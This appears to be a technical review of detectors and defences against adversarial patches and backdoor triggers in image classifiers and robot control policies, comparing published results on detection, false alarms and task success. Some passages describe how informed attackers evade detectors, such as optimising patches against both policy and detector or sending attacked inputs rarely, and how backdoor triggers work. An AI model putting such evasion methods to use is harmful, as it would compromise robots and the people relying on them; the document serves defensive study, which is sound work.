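One way to defend against informed attackers is to train the detector on the kind of attack they would use. The detector in *Learning to Verify* is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the protected classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train it to recover the correct label from images altered to fool both networks. Like Han and colleagues' detector, it treats an input as suspect when the second network gives low probability to the classifier's label.

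The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, counting only attacks that fooled the classifier. Each attack targeted the detector in its row. The pixel-limited attack was PGD with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, and the Euclidean attack limited the overall size of the change.

| Detector | Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest probability | Pixel-limited | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
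| Energy (combines all output scores) | Pixel-limited | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance of features | Pixel-limited | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Trained on internal activations | Pixel-limited | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Verifier | Pixel-limited | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| Verifier | Euclidean | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the four standard detectors had AUROCs of 0.03 or less, so they almost always scored attacked images as cleaner than clean ones. The verifier's AUROC was 0.82 because of the detector-aware training, and it dropped to 0.01 without that training.

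The verifier's results are also plausible by Tramèr's check. On CIFAR-10, 57% of successful attacks got past it, the false-alarm rate was 5.6%, and the classifier's error rate was 7%. That leaves about 30% robust accuracy at 8/255, which implies a classifier with 30% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% that Tramèr gave as the best known figure.

The verifier did about equally well against two other pixel-limited attacks that were absent from its training. The Euclidean attack defeated it on two of the three datasets but not on STL-10, possibly because of image size. STL-10 photographs are 96×96, and the longer processing time suggests that Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept them that size. The same Euclidean limit is then spread over nine times as many pixels, so the average change to each is about a third as large. If image size is the explanation, the 62% reflects a weaker attack and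 is little evidence of how well the verifier detects new types of change.

### Information the attacker can't change

The main reply to this pessimism is that a detector may have information out of the attacker's reach, such as the joint readings VPC uses.

Tramèr's proof for small pixel changes still holds if we treat the joint readings as a part of the input that the attacker can't change. But the resulting classifier uses the joint readings as well as the image, so there is no reason to compare it with the best classifiers that use images alone. A high detection rate therefore no longer implies an implausible breakthrough in robust classification.

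In some tests where the attacker knew about the detector, evading it made the attack less effective. When Wang, Xu and Li optimised patches to both disrupt OpenVLA and evade VPC, evading detection weakened the attack until it had little more effect than a patch of random noise. *SpaNN* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a patch detector that has no extra sensors. As the attacker put more weight on avoiding detection, the attack lost effectiveness faster than the detector lost accuracy. A falling detection rate matters much less if the undetected patches are harmless, so the useful figure is the share of attacks that both evade the detector and cause a failure.

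These results are encouraging, but the VPC test adapted only one existing attack and used only one LIBERO suite. The randomised detector from 2017 also withstood the first attempt to evade it. VPC can't detect a patch that leaves the robot's view of its own arm intact, so an informed attacker could switch to one.

A detector can also gain information by examining many inputs together. Zhou and colleagues report that their batch test, USAD, remains effective against a detector-aware attack. Carlini and Wagner had found that an older batch test missed their attack on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images, so the choice of statistic matters. But an attacker who knows about a batch test may be able to evade it without disguising the attacked images, just by sending them rarely, since USAD often misses batches that contain only a few.

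### Computing after the input arrives

Recent theory suggests that defenders can also gain an advantage by doing extra computation once the input is known. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compared detecting adversarial inputs with mitigating them, which means answering correctly anyway. They proved that the two are equivalent for classification. Among tasks with many valid answers, they constructed one in which mitigation is possible but detection is impossible, given standard types of cryptographic assumption.

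Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, extended this work by asking how much computing each side needs. They proved that if the stronger side's computing budget is roughly the square of the weaker side's, every learnable classification task has either one attack that fools every weaker defender or one defence that withstands every weaker attacker. The proof relies on each input having a single correct label, so if two models disagree, at least one is wrong.

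When a task has many valid answers, two models can disagree and both be right. One constructed example of such a task, with a slightly smaller gap in computing, has no universal attack and no fixed defence that works. A defender can still succeed by doing more computing after receiving the input.

Robot control resembles this second kind of task, since there are many good ways to pick up a cup. But the example uses encryption to make the proof work, and its attacker can send any input, not just a slightly altered one, so it doesn't show that a robot would benefit from more computing. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation of defences that adapt to each input. None of those defences improved on fixed ones under detector-aware or similarly informed attacks, and all of them needed more computation.

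## Why can detection carry over while task success does not?

A detector only flags adversarial inputs. Some response must then help the policy finish its task, and that response can fail on a new policy even when detection is perfect. Horiba and colleagues separated the effects of detection and response by replacing their real detector with a perfect one, which raised task success by less than one percentage point on average.

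The most direct test would be to move a trained detector, unchanged, from one policy to another and measure both detection and task success on each. No published experiment with adversarial inputs seems to have done this. Wang et al. measured both on OpenVLA and π0, but refitted their detector to each policy. Huang et al. and Zhang et al. moved failure detectors unchanged, but measured only how well the detectors predicted failure.

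*TrustVLA* (2026) comes close for a related threat, the backdoor, in which an attacker plants a trigger during training that later makes the policy misbehave. It reports detection, false alarms and task success separately, and includes a transfer test on π0.5. Backdoors differ from adversarial examples in that the attacker alters the model as well as the input. For adversarial patches, the tests by Horiba and colleagues on π0.5 and SmolVLA are the closest substitute.

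### Damping one internal feature

Horiba and colleagues first train a sparse autoencoder on each policy's internal activity during clean attempts. The autoencoder is a network that rewrites the activity at one layer as a sum of features, with only 12 active at a time for π0.5 and 6 for SmolVLA. They then switch a patch on and off during ten development attempts and pick the feature whose activation follows the patch most consistently.

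When their linear probe flags a patch, the system changes the representation h of every image and text token at the feature's layer:

h ← h − λzd

Here z is how active the feature is, d is its direction, and λ is the strength of the damping. A λ of 1 would remove the feature completely. Horiba and colleagues used values between 0.2 and 0.3 in the main tests because stronger damping lowered task success even under attack. The probe reads either the layer being corrected or an earlier one, so the damping takes effect on the same frame as the alarm.

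Each policy had its own separately fitted autoencoder, feature and probe, and its own newly computed patch, so this is transfer of type (c).

The attack, UADA, pushes the policy's actions away from the correct ones. The patch appeared three or ten times during an attempt, for ten frames each time. Each success rate in the main tests comes from 500 attempts, 50 at each of ten LIBERO-Long tasks. SmolVLA used two cameras, while π0.5 used one because Horiba and colleagues had fine-tuned it with the wrist camera blacked out.

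On π0.5, the probe caught 81.8% of attacked frames when the patch appeared three times and 84.9% when it appeared ten times, with false-alarm rates of 0.39% and 0.71% respectively. Horiba and colleagues list no detection rates for SmolVLA, so it is unclear how well detection carried over.

The table gives task success rates. In the oracle rows, damping turns on when the patch is actually present, and in the always-on rows it runs on every frame.

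| Policy and response | No patch | 3 appearances | 10 appearances | Patch always visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 54.4% | 46.8% | 26.0% | 12.4% |
| π0.5, probe | 54.6% | 49.2% | 32.4% | 9.0% |
| π0.5, oracle | – | 52.2% | 29.2% | 7.4% |
| π0.5, always on | 35.2% | 9.4% | 16.2% | 7.4% |
| SmolVLA, none | 41.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| SmolVLA, probe | 36.6% | 19.6% | 7.6% | 1.6% |
| SmolVLA, oracle | – | 22.8% | 7.4% | 1.6% |
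| SmolVLA, always on | 19.0% | 18.4% | 4.8% | 1.6% |

The probe raises task success most on π0.5 with ten appearances, from 26.0% to 32.4%, still far below the clean rate of 54.4%. On SmolVLA, the matching gain is 1.4 points, and clean success drops by 4.8 points.

The always-on rates for π0.5 aren't directly comparable because Horiba and colleagues tuned λ separately for each attack frequency, using 0.3 when the patch appeared three times and 0.2 when it appeared ten times. This probably explains why always-on damping did more damage when the patch appeared less often. A deployer wouldn't know the attack frequency in advance, but the two values are close enough that one setting might work for both.

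### Which differences could be chance

If a policy succeeds in a share p of 500 attempts, the standard error of that rate is √(p(1 − p)/500). This is 1.96 percentage points for a rate of 26.0% and 2.09 for 32.4%. The standard error of the difference between them is √(1.96² + 2.09²), or about 2.9 points. If two conditions have the same true success rate, a difference of more than twice its standard error appears less than one time in twenty.

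| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 10 appearances, probe against none | +6.4 | 2.9 |
| π0.5, 3 appearances, probe against none | +2.4 | 3.2 |
| SmolVLA, 10 appearances, probe against none | +1.4 | 1.6 |
| SmolVLA, 3 appearances, probe against none | +1.0 | 2.5 |
| SmolVLA, no patch, probe against none | −4.8 | 3.1 |
| π0.5, no patch, always on against none | −19.2 | 3.1 |
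| SmolVLA, no patch, always on against none | −22.4 | 2.8 |
| π0.5, patch always visible, oracle against none | −5.0 | 1.9 |

Of the four gains under intermittent attack, only the 6.4 points on π0.5 can be distinguished from noise, and only barely, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 12 points. Because it is the largest of the four, chance may have inflated it. The four gains average 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.3, so the method probably helps a little overall. The two SmolVLA gains average 1.2 points with a standard error of 1.5, which is consistent with no benefit.

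The drop in SmolVLA's clean success could also be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from an 11-point loss to a 1-point gain. The harm from always-on damping is far too large on both policies to be chance.

These calculations treat all attempts as independent. If every condition used the same starting positions, comparing them attempt by attempt could detect smaller differences, but the paper lists only the totals.

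### An alarm does not restore missing information

Oracle detection shows how much a better detector could have improved task success. Across the two policies and two attack frequencies, it beat the probe by an average of 0.7 points, with a standard error of 1.3. On π0.5 with ten appearances, task success with the oracle was only 29.2%, about 25 points below the clean rate, so a better probe could not have closed that gap. On SmolVLA, task success was 7.4% with the oracle and 6.2% with no defence, so it would not have carried over even if detection had done so perfectly.

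The response to a detected patch is probably too narrow to restore task success. A patch can disturb many of the features a policy uses to locate the gripper and the objects, but the damping only removes between a fifth and a third of one feature that signals the patch. It does not restore any information about where the bowl is.

Horiba and colleagues also damped randomly chosen features on π0.5, using the same detector. Damping some of them raised success, though by less than damping the selected feature, and damping others lowered it. The selected feature therefore matters, but the patch may not cause failure mainly through a feature that tracks it closely.

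A second patch makes this clearer. Horiba and colleagues pasted an ordinary picture of a robot gripper into π0.5's camera image, without optimising it, and trained a new probe to detect it. These are the success rates:

| Response on π0.5 | 3 appearances | 10 appearances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 4.4% |
| Probe | 46.4% | 33.6% |
| Oracle | 50.0% | 31.8% |
| Always on | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the gripper picture appeared ten times, success fell by 50 points, and the probe-triggered response recovered 29 of them, or 58%. Under UADA, it recovered 23% of the loss. Yet in a separate test on clean frames, the gripper probe had the higher false-alarm rate, at 9.45% compared with 1.47% for the UADA probe.

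One possible explanation is that the gripper picture mainly looks like a second robot to the policy, which one feature may capture well, while UADA's optimised pattern disturbs the policy in more ways. Horiba and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### The attack may do little harm on the new policy

A detector can respond to how a patch looks even when the patch hardly affects the policy. Horiba and colleagues tested the UADA probe on unoptimised patches. It flagged 5.7% of frames with a white patch, 2.2% with a black patch, and every frame with a patch of random noise. The gripper probe flagged between 16% and 23% of frames for each patch. The UADA probe therefore flags random noise as well as real attacks, although the two may differ greatly in how much harm they do.

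The same problem arises when an attacker computes a patch on one policy and uses it on another. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced the UPA-RFAS attack in *When Robots Obey the Patch*. They computed patches on OpenVLA and used them on OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that has a faster fine-tuning recipe and outputs chunks of actions. Task success fell from 98.25% to 5.75%. On π0, it fell only from 92% to 86%, according to the paper's supplement.

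Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, found much stronger transfer to π0. They computed a patch on FastWAM, a world action model, which learns both to predict how the scene will change and to choose actions. The patch maximised the change in the internal features that FastWAM uses to produce its actions. It lowered π0's success rate from 93% to about 24%.

In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) computed a patch on a public image encoder, without using any robot policy. The patch nearly eliminated task success on several world action models. In the same paper, UPA-RFAS patches made on a VLA model did little more damage than random ones when moved to FastWAM.

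| Attack | Patch computed on | Used on | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | 98.25% | – | 5.75% |
| UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA | π0 | 92.00% | – | 86.00% |
| UPA-RFAS | a VLA model | FastWAM | 97.65% | 81.45% | 76.55% |
| *One Patch, Many Policies* | FastWAM | OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 49.25% |
| *One Patch, Many Policies* | FastWAM | π0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 24.25% |
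| TAPDreamer | an image encoder | DreamWAM-joint | 97.70% | 86.10% | 1.00% |

Shared components explain part of the pattern. OpenVLA-OFT inherits much of OpenVLA, and several world action models reuse the same image encoder. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes patches computed on Prismatic-7B, the vision-language model underlying OpenVLA. These patches lowered OpenVLA's average success to 33.2%, well below its rate with a random patch. But shared components can't explain all of it, because the FastWAM patch did more damage to π0 than to FastWAM itself, which still succeeded in 35% of attempts.

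A patch's position matters as much as the policy it attacks. π0 succeeded in 24% of attempts when Liu and colleagues placed their patch on the table beneath the object the robot had to move, and in 77% when they put the same patch at the lower right of the table. The TAPDreamer patch reduced FastWAM's success rate to zero when it was in the upper-left corner of the image, but the rate was at least 93.5% when the researchers moved the patch to any other corner without recomputing it.

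The detection rate alone can't distinguish between these situations. VPC detected UPA-RFAS patches on π0 with an average AUROC of 0.986, although on LIBERO-Object π0 did as well with the patch as without it. If an attack lowers success from 92% to 86%, even a perfect defence can recover only six points. Showing a clear benefit from a defence that recovers half of that would take well over a thousand attempts per condition. Detection results on a new policy should therefore be reported with the success rate without the patch and the success rate with the patch but no defence.

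### The damage can outlast the patch

A policy that acts on false information changes its surroundings. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the harm remains after the patch is gone. Their test is the best case for a delayed detector because it assumes that the response removes the attack completely.

They ran OpenVLA-OFT under the EDPA patch attack and saved the simulator's state at the end of each action chunk. They then restored a saved state, removed the patch and let the same policy continue for its remaining steps. Standard LIBERO snapshots omit some of the state, including the gripper's internal command and the position of some fixtures, so they saved that too. They checked that a restored attempt reproduced the original actions exactly.

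Wu and colleagues started the clock when the patch first had a sustained effect on the policy's actions. Five chunks later, which is about two seconds of robot time, they compared the patch with several controls. A random patch tested whether covering part of the image was enough to cause the harm. Two other controls added action errors of the same size as the attack's, in either a random direction that kept changing or one that stayed fixed. These are the shares of attempts that still succeeded after the disturbance ended:

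| Disturbance for five chunks | LIBERO-Long | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |
| Action errors in a fixed direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Action errors in changing directions | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Random patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

On LIBERO-Long, almost two-thirds of these attempts would still have failed even if a perfectly accurate detector had flagged the patch after a two-second delay and the patch had then been removed perfectly. The policy recovered more often when the patch was removed earlier, in 77.9% of attempts with removal at the onset of the effect and 64.9% with removal two chunks later.

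The attack leads the robot into states that are harder to recover from than those that errors of the same size would cause. Wu and colleagues could not identify what makes recovery harder. No object left the workspace, and every failed attempt reached the step limit, so some might have succeeded with more time.

The original OpenVLA did even worse, recovering in 3% of attempts after an attack of the same length, compared with 42% after a random patch. Both policies share a backbone, and the study covers one kind of attack in simulation, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

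The TAPDreamer experiments distinguish the policy's commands from their physical effects. After Lu and colleagues removed their patch, FastWAM's gripper commands shifted back towards closing the next time the model planned. The robot could correct some errors in its position, but an object it had dropped or misplaced could remain out of reach.

Policies may also differ in how well they use the clean frames between attacks. Zhang and colleagues note that π0.5 can go back for an object it missed, while SmolVLA may fail. This could help explain why three brief appearances of UADA lowered task success by 23 points for SmolVLA but only 8 for π0.5. Horiba and colleagues also computed a different patch for each policy, so the comparison can't show whether SmolVLA faced a stronger attack or was less able to recover.

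### A persistent attack leaves no clean frames

Intermittent attacks give the policy time to correct itself between appearances. The precision figures for the probe on π0.5 imply that the patch was visible in roughly 6% of frames when it appeared three times and 19% when it appeared ten times. A printed sticker doesn't give the policy that time, because it stays in the scene unless something moves or covers it.

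When Horiba and colleagues left the patch in view for the whole attempt, their defence stopped helping. With oracle detection, π0.5's success rate fell from 12.4% to 7.4%, a larger drop than chance would explain if this test also used 500 attempts. Oracle detection is the same as always-on damping here because every frame is attacked. Damping triggered by the probe did slightly less harm, perhaps because the probe missed some frames and left them undamped. SmolVLA's success rate was below 2% with or without the defence.

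A permanent patch doesn't always prevent recovery, however. Zhu and colleagues kept patches at fixed positions throughout each attempt, and their defence, RECLAIM, raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 52.9%. RECLAIM edits the suspicious part of the image before the policy uses it, for example by blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings. Much of the scene outside the patch is still usable, so removing the patch's influence can give the policy a nearly clean view on every frame. Damping one feature leaves most of that influence in place, and errors keep accumulating because there are no clean frames.

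### The response may depend on one model's internals

RECLAIM's success on OpenVLA did not carry over to NORA, a smaller open-source VLA model. Zhu and colleagues did test this second policy, with the same UADA attack set-up and a separate calibration of the defence:

| Policy | No patch | UADA, no defence | UADA, RECLAIM | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 68.75% | 0.00% | 52.92% | 77% |
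| NORA | 61.25% | 37.08% | 40.12% | 13% |

Zhu and colleagues present the NORA result as evidence that different VLA models can be protected. The evidence is weak because the gain is only three points, and its standard error would be about 4.4 points with 240 attempts per condition. The rate of 40.12% also doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes in 240 attempts, so the count of attempts may be incomplete.

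RECLAIM chooses its edits by how much they reduce the policy's attention to a region and how certain they make its next action. These signals may be less useful in NORA. But the paper gives no detection rate for either policy, so missed patches could equally explain why task success does not carry over.

The TAPDreamer paper has more direct evidence that a repair has to suit the model. The researchers ran each model with the patch, then replaced the activity in one part of the model with that part's activity on a clean image. In Motus, a world action model, restoring the branch that represents how the scene changes removed 93% to 99% of the patch's effect on the actions, while restoring the branch that interprets images and language removed only 10% to 27%. In DreamWAM-joint, restoring the predicted future scene also repaired much of the damage.

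Correcting the language branch would therefore do little for Motus, even if a detector reading that branch recognised every patch. A detector needs only a trace of the attack somewhere in the network, but repair has to correct the activity that determines the actions, which may be processed in a different place in each architecture.

### Clean success limits recovery

A defence can't normally raise success above what the policy achieves without an attack. In Horiba and colleagues' tests, the success rate without an attack was 54.4% for π0.5 and 41.4% for SmolVLA, whose developers list 71% for the same suite. NORA completed only 5% of LIBERO-Long attempts without a patch, so no defence could have shown a useful gain there.

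To compare policies with different ceilings, we can divide the success recovered by the success lost:

(success with defence − success under attack) / (clean success − success under attack)

With ten appearances of UADA, the share of lost success recovered is 6.4/28.4, or 23%, for π0.5 and 1.4/35.2, or 4%, for SmolVLA. SmolVLA lost more success and recovered less of it, so its lower ceiling doesn't explain the poor result. By contrast, VPC recovered about nine-tenths of the loss on both OpenVLA and π0, although π0's ceiling is much higher.

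This measure is unstable when the attack does little harm. With three appearances on π0.5, the loss was 7.6 points and the gain was 2.4, which gives 32%, but random variation in either number could change that percentage greatly.

### Errors per frame add up over an attempt

A false-alarm rate of 0.71% sounds negligible, but a robot task can take hundreds of frames. Over 300 clean frames, the expected number of false alarms is 300 × 0.0071, or about two. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be

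1 − (1 − 0.0071)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.88

False alarms aren't independent, because consecutive frames look almost the same. A shadow that triggers the probe once will probably trigger it again on the next frame. If false alarms came in runs of ten frames, the same rate would produce a run in about one of every five attempts. Each attempt would still average the same number of false alarms, but far fewer attempts would contain any.

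The effect of false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. If π0.5 stopped for good at the first alarm, its clean success of 54.4% would fall to about 6% if errors were independent, or 44% if they came in runs of ten. With the mild damping that Horiba and colleagues used, clean success on π0.5 didn't fall. This is plausible, since damping every frame lowered success by 19 points, and damping fewer than one frame in a hundred should reduce it by much less than one point.

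By the same reasoning, SmolVLA's clean result looks odd. Damping every frame lowered it by 22.4 points, and probe-triggered damping lowered it by 4.8. If the drop is proportional to the number of damped frames, the probe must have fired on about 21% of clean frames, ten times the 2% limit used to set its threshold. Either the threshold didn't keep false alarms within that limit during the test, or a few badly timed alarms caused most of the drop, or much of the drop was due to chance. A false-alarm rate for SmolVLA would help to settle this.

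The probe also misses more frames as the patch appears more often. At the measured detection rates on π0.5, it misses about 5 of 30 attacked frames when the patch appears three times, and 15 of 100 when it appears ten times. The oracle results suggest that these misses had little effect on task success here, but only because damping helped so little on the frames the probe detected. With a more effective response, the same misses could matter much more.

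Responding to a harmless patch can also do more damage than ignoring it. Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM with a plain grey patch and with a UADA patch whose pixels they had shuffled. On its own, neither patch lowered OpenVLA's overall success by more than about a point. But RECLAIM cut success on LIBERO-Long from 53% to 28% with the grey patch and from 43% to 18% with the shuffled one. The areas RECLAIM edited hardly overlapped with the patches, so it was mostly altering other parts of the scene.

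## What can a policy do after an alarm, and which responses carry over?

Responses that correct the image before it reaches the policy are the easiest to reuse, because the next policy will also take an image as input. Responses that alter a model's features or parameters usually need refitting. Stopping the robot works with any architecture, but it abandons the task. Researchers who tested a response on more than one architecture recalibrated or retrained it for each, so the evidence is about type (c) transfer.

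| Response | What it uses from the protected model | What a new policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Act on a predicted image | Outputs | Possibly a new threshold and predictor |
| Denoise the observation | Parameters, to compute training attacks | A new denoiser |
| Paint over a suspicious region | Internal features and attention | New calibration on clean attempts |
| Compare actions under many masks | Outputs, many times per decision | New calibration, sometimes fine-tuning |
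| Make the image encoder robust | Encoder parameters | New training, or an update from a compatible encoder |
| Stop | Nothing | Nothing |

Horiba and colleagues' feature damping is among the hardest to reuse, since each policy needs its own feature and probe.

### Acting on a predicted image

An early defence of this kind protected agents that play Atari games from the screen image. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a separate network to predict the current frame x̂ from earlier frames and the agent's earlier actions. The policy π processes both the predicted frame and the real frame x, which gives two sets of action probabilities. The system raises an alarm when

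Σ |π(x̂) − π(x)| > H

where the sum runs over the available actions and H is the threshold. Suppose there are two actions, and the policy gives "up" a probability of 0.9 on the real frame but 0.1 on the predicted one. The sum is then 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, close to the maximum of 2. After an alarm, the agent chooses its action from the predicted frame.

Lin and colleagues trained the predictor on a million attack-free frames per game. They recorded the frames while the agent took a random action 30% of the time, so the predictor also learned from situations the agent would normally avoid.

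The experiments covered Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. With half of the frames under attack, the frame-prediction method generally detected attacks better than feature squeezing and two other detectors. Agents that acted on the predicted frames kept performing well even when the attacker altered a large share of the frames. Agents that responded to the same alarms with random actions did worse, so the benefit depended on the response as well as the detection.

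In the detection tests, Lin and colleagues counted an altered frame as an attack only if it changed the agent's action, so a detector got no credit for catching alterations that left the action unchanged. This rule suits their detector, which measures changes in the action probabilities and would probably miss many of those alterations.

The method depends on accurate prediction. When the researchers ran Pong with predictors saved at different stages of training, those with smaller prediction errors detected attacks better. They considered the method suitable for games and controlled indoor robotics, but hard to extend to settings where the scene varies a lot.

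Lin and colleagues describe the defence as independent of the policy, but they tested only one type of agent, a deep Q-network. The predictor does not use the policy's internals, so it could in principle be kept when the policy changes. However, a new policy may reach situations missing from the predictor's training data, and its action probabilities may need a different threshold.

This response is also a poor fit for printed patches. A sticker that has been in view for several seconds appears in the earlier frames too, so an accurate predictor would probably reproduce it. The Atari attacks, by contrast, were limited to perturbations of 0.003, which is less than 1/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

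The attacker in these tests didn't know about the defence. Lin and colleagues argued that fooling the predictor as well would be difficult, and they knew of no predictor that could be made to output an adversarial frame. That argument is weaker now because TAPDreamer patches have disrupted several models that predict how a scene will change.

### Denoising the observation

Another option is to estimate what the observation would have been without the attack. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, did this for five simulated walking robots. Their policies receive 11 to 376 numbers describing the robot's state, so the results don't directly apply to camera images.

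The detector is a recurrent autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations. It raises an alarm when any number in the latest observation differs too much from its reconstruction. A second network of the same type, the denoiser, then replaces the observation with an estimate of the clean one. Xiong and colleagues recorded clean observations and computed attacks on them afterwards to train the denoiser, so training did not require any robot to fall.

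They protected policies trained with two different algorithms, TD3 and PPO. The table gives the average reward over four attacks:

| Robot | Policy | Attack, no defence | Attack, defence | No attack, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | TD3 | 812 | 2,912 | 3,506 |
| Hopper | PPO | 359 | 3,001 | 3,201 |
| Walker2d | TD3 | 545 | 4,411 | 4,712 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 1,324 | 2,414 | 3,980 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | 1,548 | 8,607 | 8,935 |
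| HalfCheetah | PPO | 961 | 4,644 | 7,634 |
| Ant | TD3 | 47 | 3,298 | 5,804 |
| Ant | PPO | 62 | 4,129 | 5,538 |
| Humanoid | TD3 | 473 | 4,786 | 5,438 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 437 | 2,999 | 4,429 |

The defence raised the reward in every case. Averaged over the five robots, defended TD3 policies earned about 84% as much reward under attack as without it, and defended PPO policies about 72%. The denoiser was not trained on two of the four attacks. But the attacks it was trained on came from the protected policy, so a new policy needs a new denoiser.

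False alarms, which only replace a good observation with a close estimate of it, did little damage. The detectors classified at least 95% of clean observations correctly, and the defended policies kept 91% to 100% of their original clean reward.

A policy can perform poorly even when its detector catches nearly every attacked observation. In one test, an attack on the Ant's PPO policy chose observations that led to actions with low expected reward. The detector missed fewer than 4% of them, yet the defended policy earned a reward of 1,042, or 19% of its reward without an attack.

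Xiong and colleagues also tested attacks that targeted the policy, detector and denoiser together. Compared with the ordinary attack, these lowered the defended policy's reward by at most 28%. In some cases they were weaker than the ordinary attack and the reward rose, once by 63%. The optimisation may have failed, as in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the randomised detector, so a better attack might do more damage.

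### Painting over a trigger

Some responses remove only the suspicious part of the image. VPC, from Wang, Xu and Li, masks cells inside the visual encoder, while TrustVLA repairs the image itself. TrustVLA defends against backdoors, and its tests don't include adversarial examples.

The method estimates the model's uncertainty at each image region and layer. In the backdoored models, a trigger made this uncertainty unusually uniform across the image and changed how it developed from layer to layer. The method combines these signs into a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set on clean attempts.

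It then looks for the trigger among regions that receive more attention in the later layers than in the model as a whole. The object the robot has to pick up also receives high attention, so the system tests each candidate region by masking it and recomputing the score. The system accepts a region as the trigger only if the region covers at most 16 image tokens, about 6% of the image, and masking it brings the score back below the threshold. It then fills in the region from its surroundings and gives the repaired image to the policy. If no region passes, the robot stops.

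On OpenVLA, the detector flagged 1,989 of 2,000 attempts with a trigger from the BadVLA attack, and none of 2,000 clean attempts. With the repair step, average task success with the trigger rose from 0% to 90.2%. When the researchers gave the repair step the trigger's true location, success was 96.1%, so most of the remaining loss came from failing to locate the trigger exactly.

The repair also worked on π0.5 after the researchers recalibrated the score on clean data:

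| LIBERO suite | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 91.2% | 0.2% | 90.8% |
| Object | 96.0% | 0.2% | 90.2% |
| Goal | 93.2% | 0.6% | 82.2% |
| LIBERO-10 | 79.8% | 0.0% | 60.6% |

The gap is widest on LIBERO-10, which has the longest tasks. The π0.5 results don't include a detection rate, so either missed triggers or poor repairs could explain the gap.

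On a real arm controlled by π0.5, the trigger was a purple wooden block. One task was to put toy strawberries in a bowl, and the other was to place and stack coloured blocks. With the trigger in view, the robot succeeded in 1 of 30 attempts at each task. TrustVLA raised this to 15 of 30 for the strawberries and 24 of 30 for the blocks, compared with 17 and 28 without the trigger. The lower strawberry score mostly reflects how often the backdoored policy failed at that task even without the trigger.

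In simulation, the defence added 6 to 21 milliseconds to the average policy call on clean images and 16 to 50 milliseconds on images with a trigger. It searched for the trigger on only 3% to 8% of the calls in triggered attempts. If those searches account for the extra time, each took roughly 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. A delay that long could matter for a fast-moving robot.

These results may not carry over to adversarial patches. A backdoored model has learned to react to its trigger in a particular way, and a patch that exploits an ordinary model might not produce the same pattern of uncertainty. The image repair could still help if another detector located the patch.

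### Checking whether actions agree

A defence can also work without locating the patch. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers different parts of the image with a fixed set of K masks and checks whether the policy still chooses similar actions. The masks are arranged so that at least one completely hides any patch up to a chosen size.

Let Aᵢ be the planned actions when mask i covers the image, and Aᵢⱼ the planned actions when mask j covers it as well. The system accepts Aᵢ if

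maxⱼ d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) / Qᵢⱼ ≤ τ

Here d measures the difference between two plans, Qᵢⱼ is how much that pair of masks normally changes the plan on clean images, and τ is the tolerance. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to Qᵢⱼ to avoid division by zero.) One of the second masks must hide the whole patch, so at least one of the plans compared with Aᵢ is unaffected by it. If all of those plans are close to Aᵢ, then Aᵢ is close to an unattacked plan, whatever the patch looks like.

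This guarantee covers the actions but doesn't ensure that the task succeeds. Even the plan made without an attack comes from a partly masked image, so it may fail if a mask covers the bowl. The guarantee also doesn't apply to patches larger than the chosen size.

When no plan passes, the robot carries out the best available one without a certificate. The results therefore list all successful attempts and, separately, those in which every decision had a certificate. These are averages over four LIBERO suites under patch attacks:

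| Policy | Success with the defence | Certified success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% |

The method needs only the policy's outputs, which makes it easier to reuse than one that uses internal features. It still requires calibration for each policy, and OpenVLA needed extra training to handle the masks.

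It is less clear how much the defence helped, because the table of results has no success rates for the same attacks without it. This matters most for π0, because other researchers found that it succeeded in 76% to 86% of attempts under UPA-RFAS patches with no defence. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without a patch, 4 of 10 with a patch, and 6 of 10 with the patch and the defence. The increase from 4 to 6 could easily be chance, and only 3 of the 6 successes had a certificate.

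A missing certificate would also make a poor alarm, because Lu, Peng and colleagues chose a tolerance that guarantees only that at least half of clean attempts will pass.

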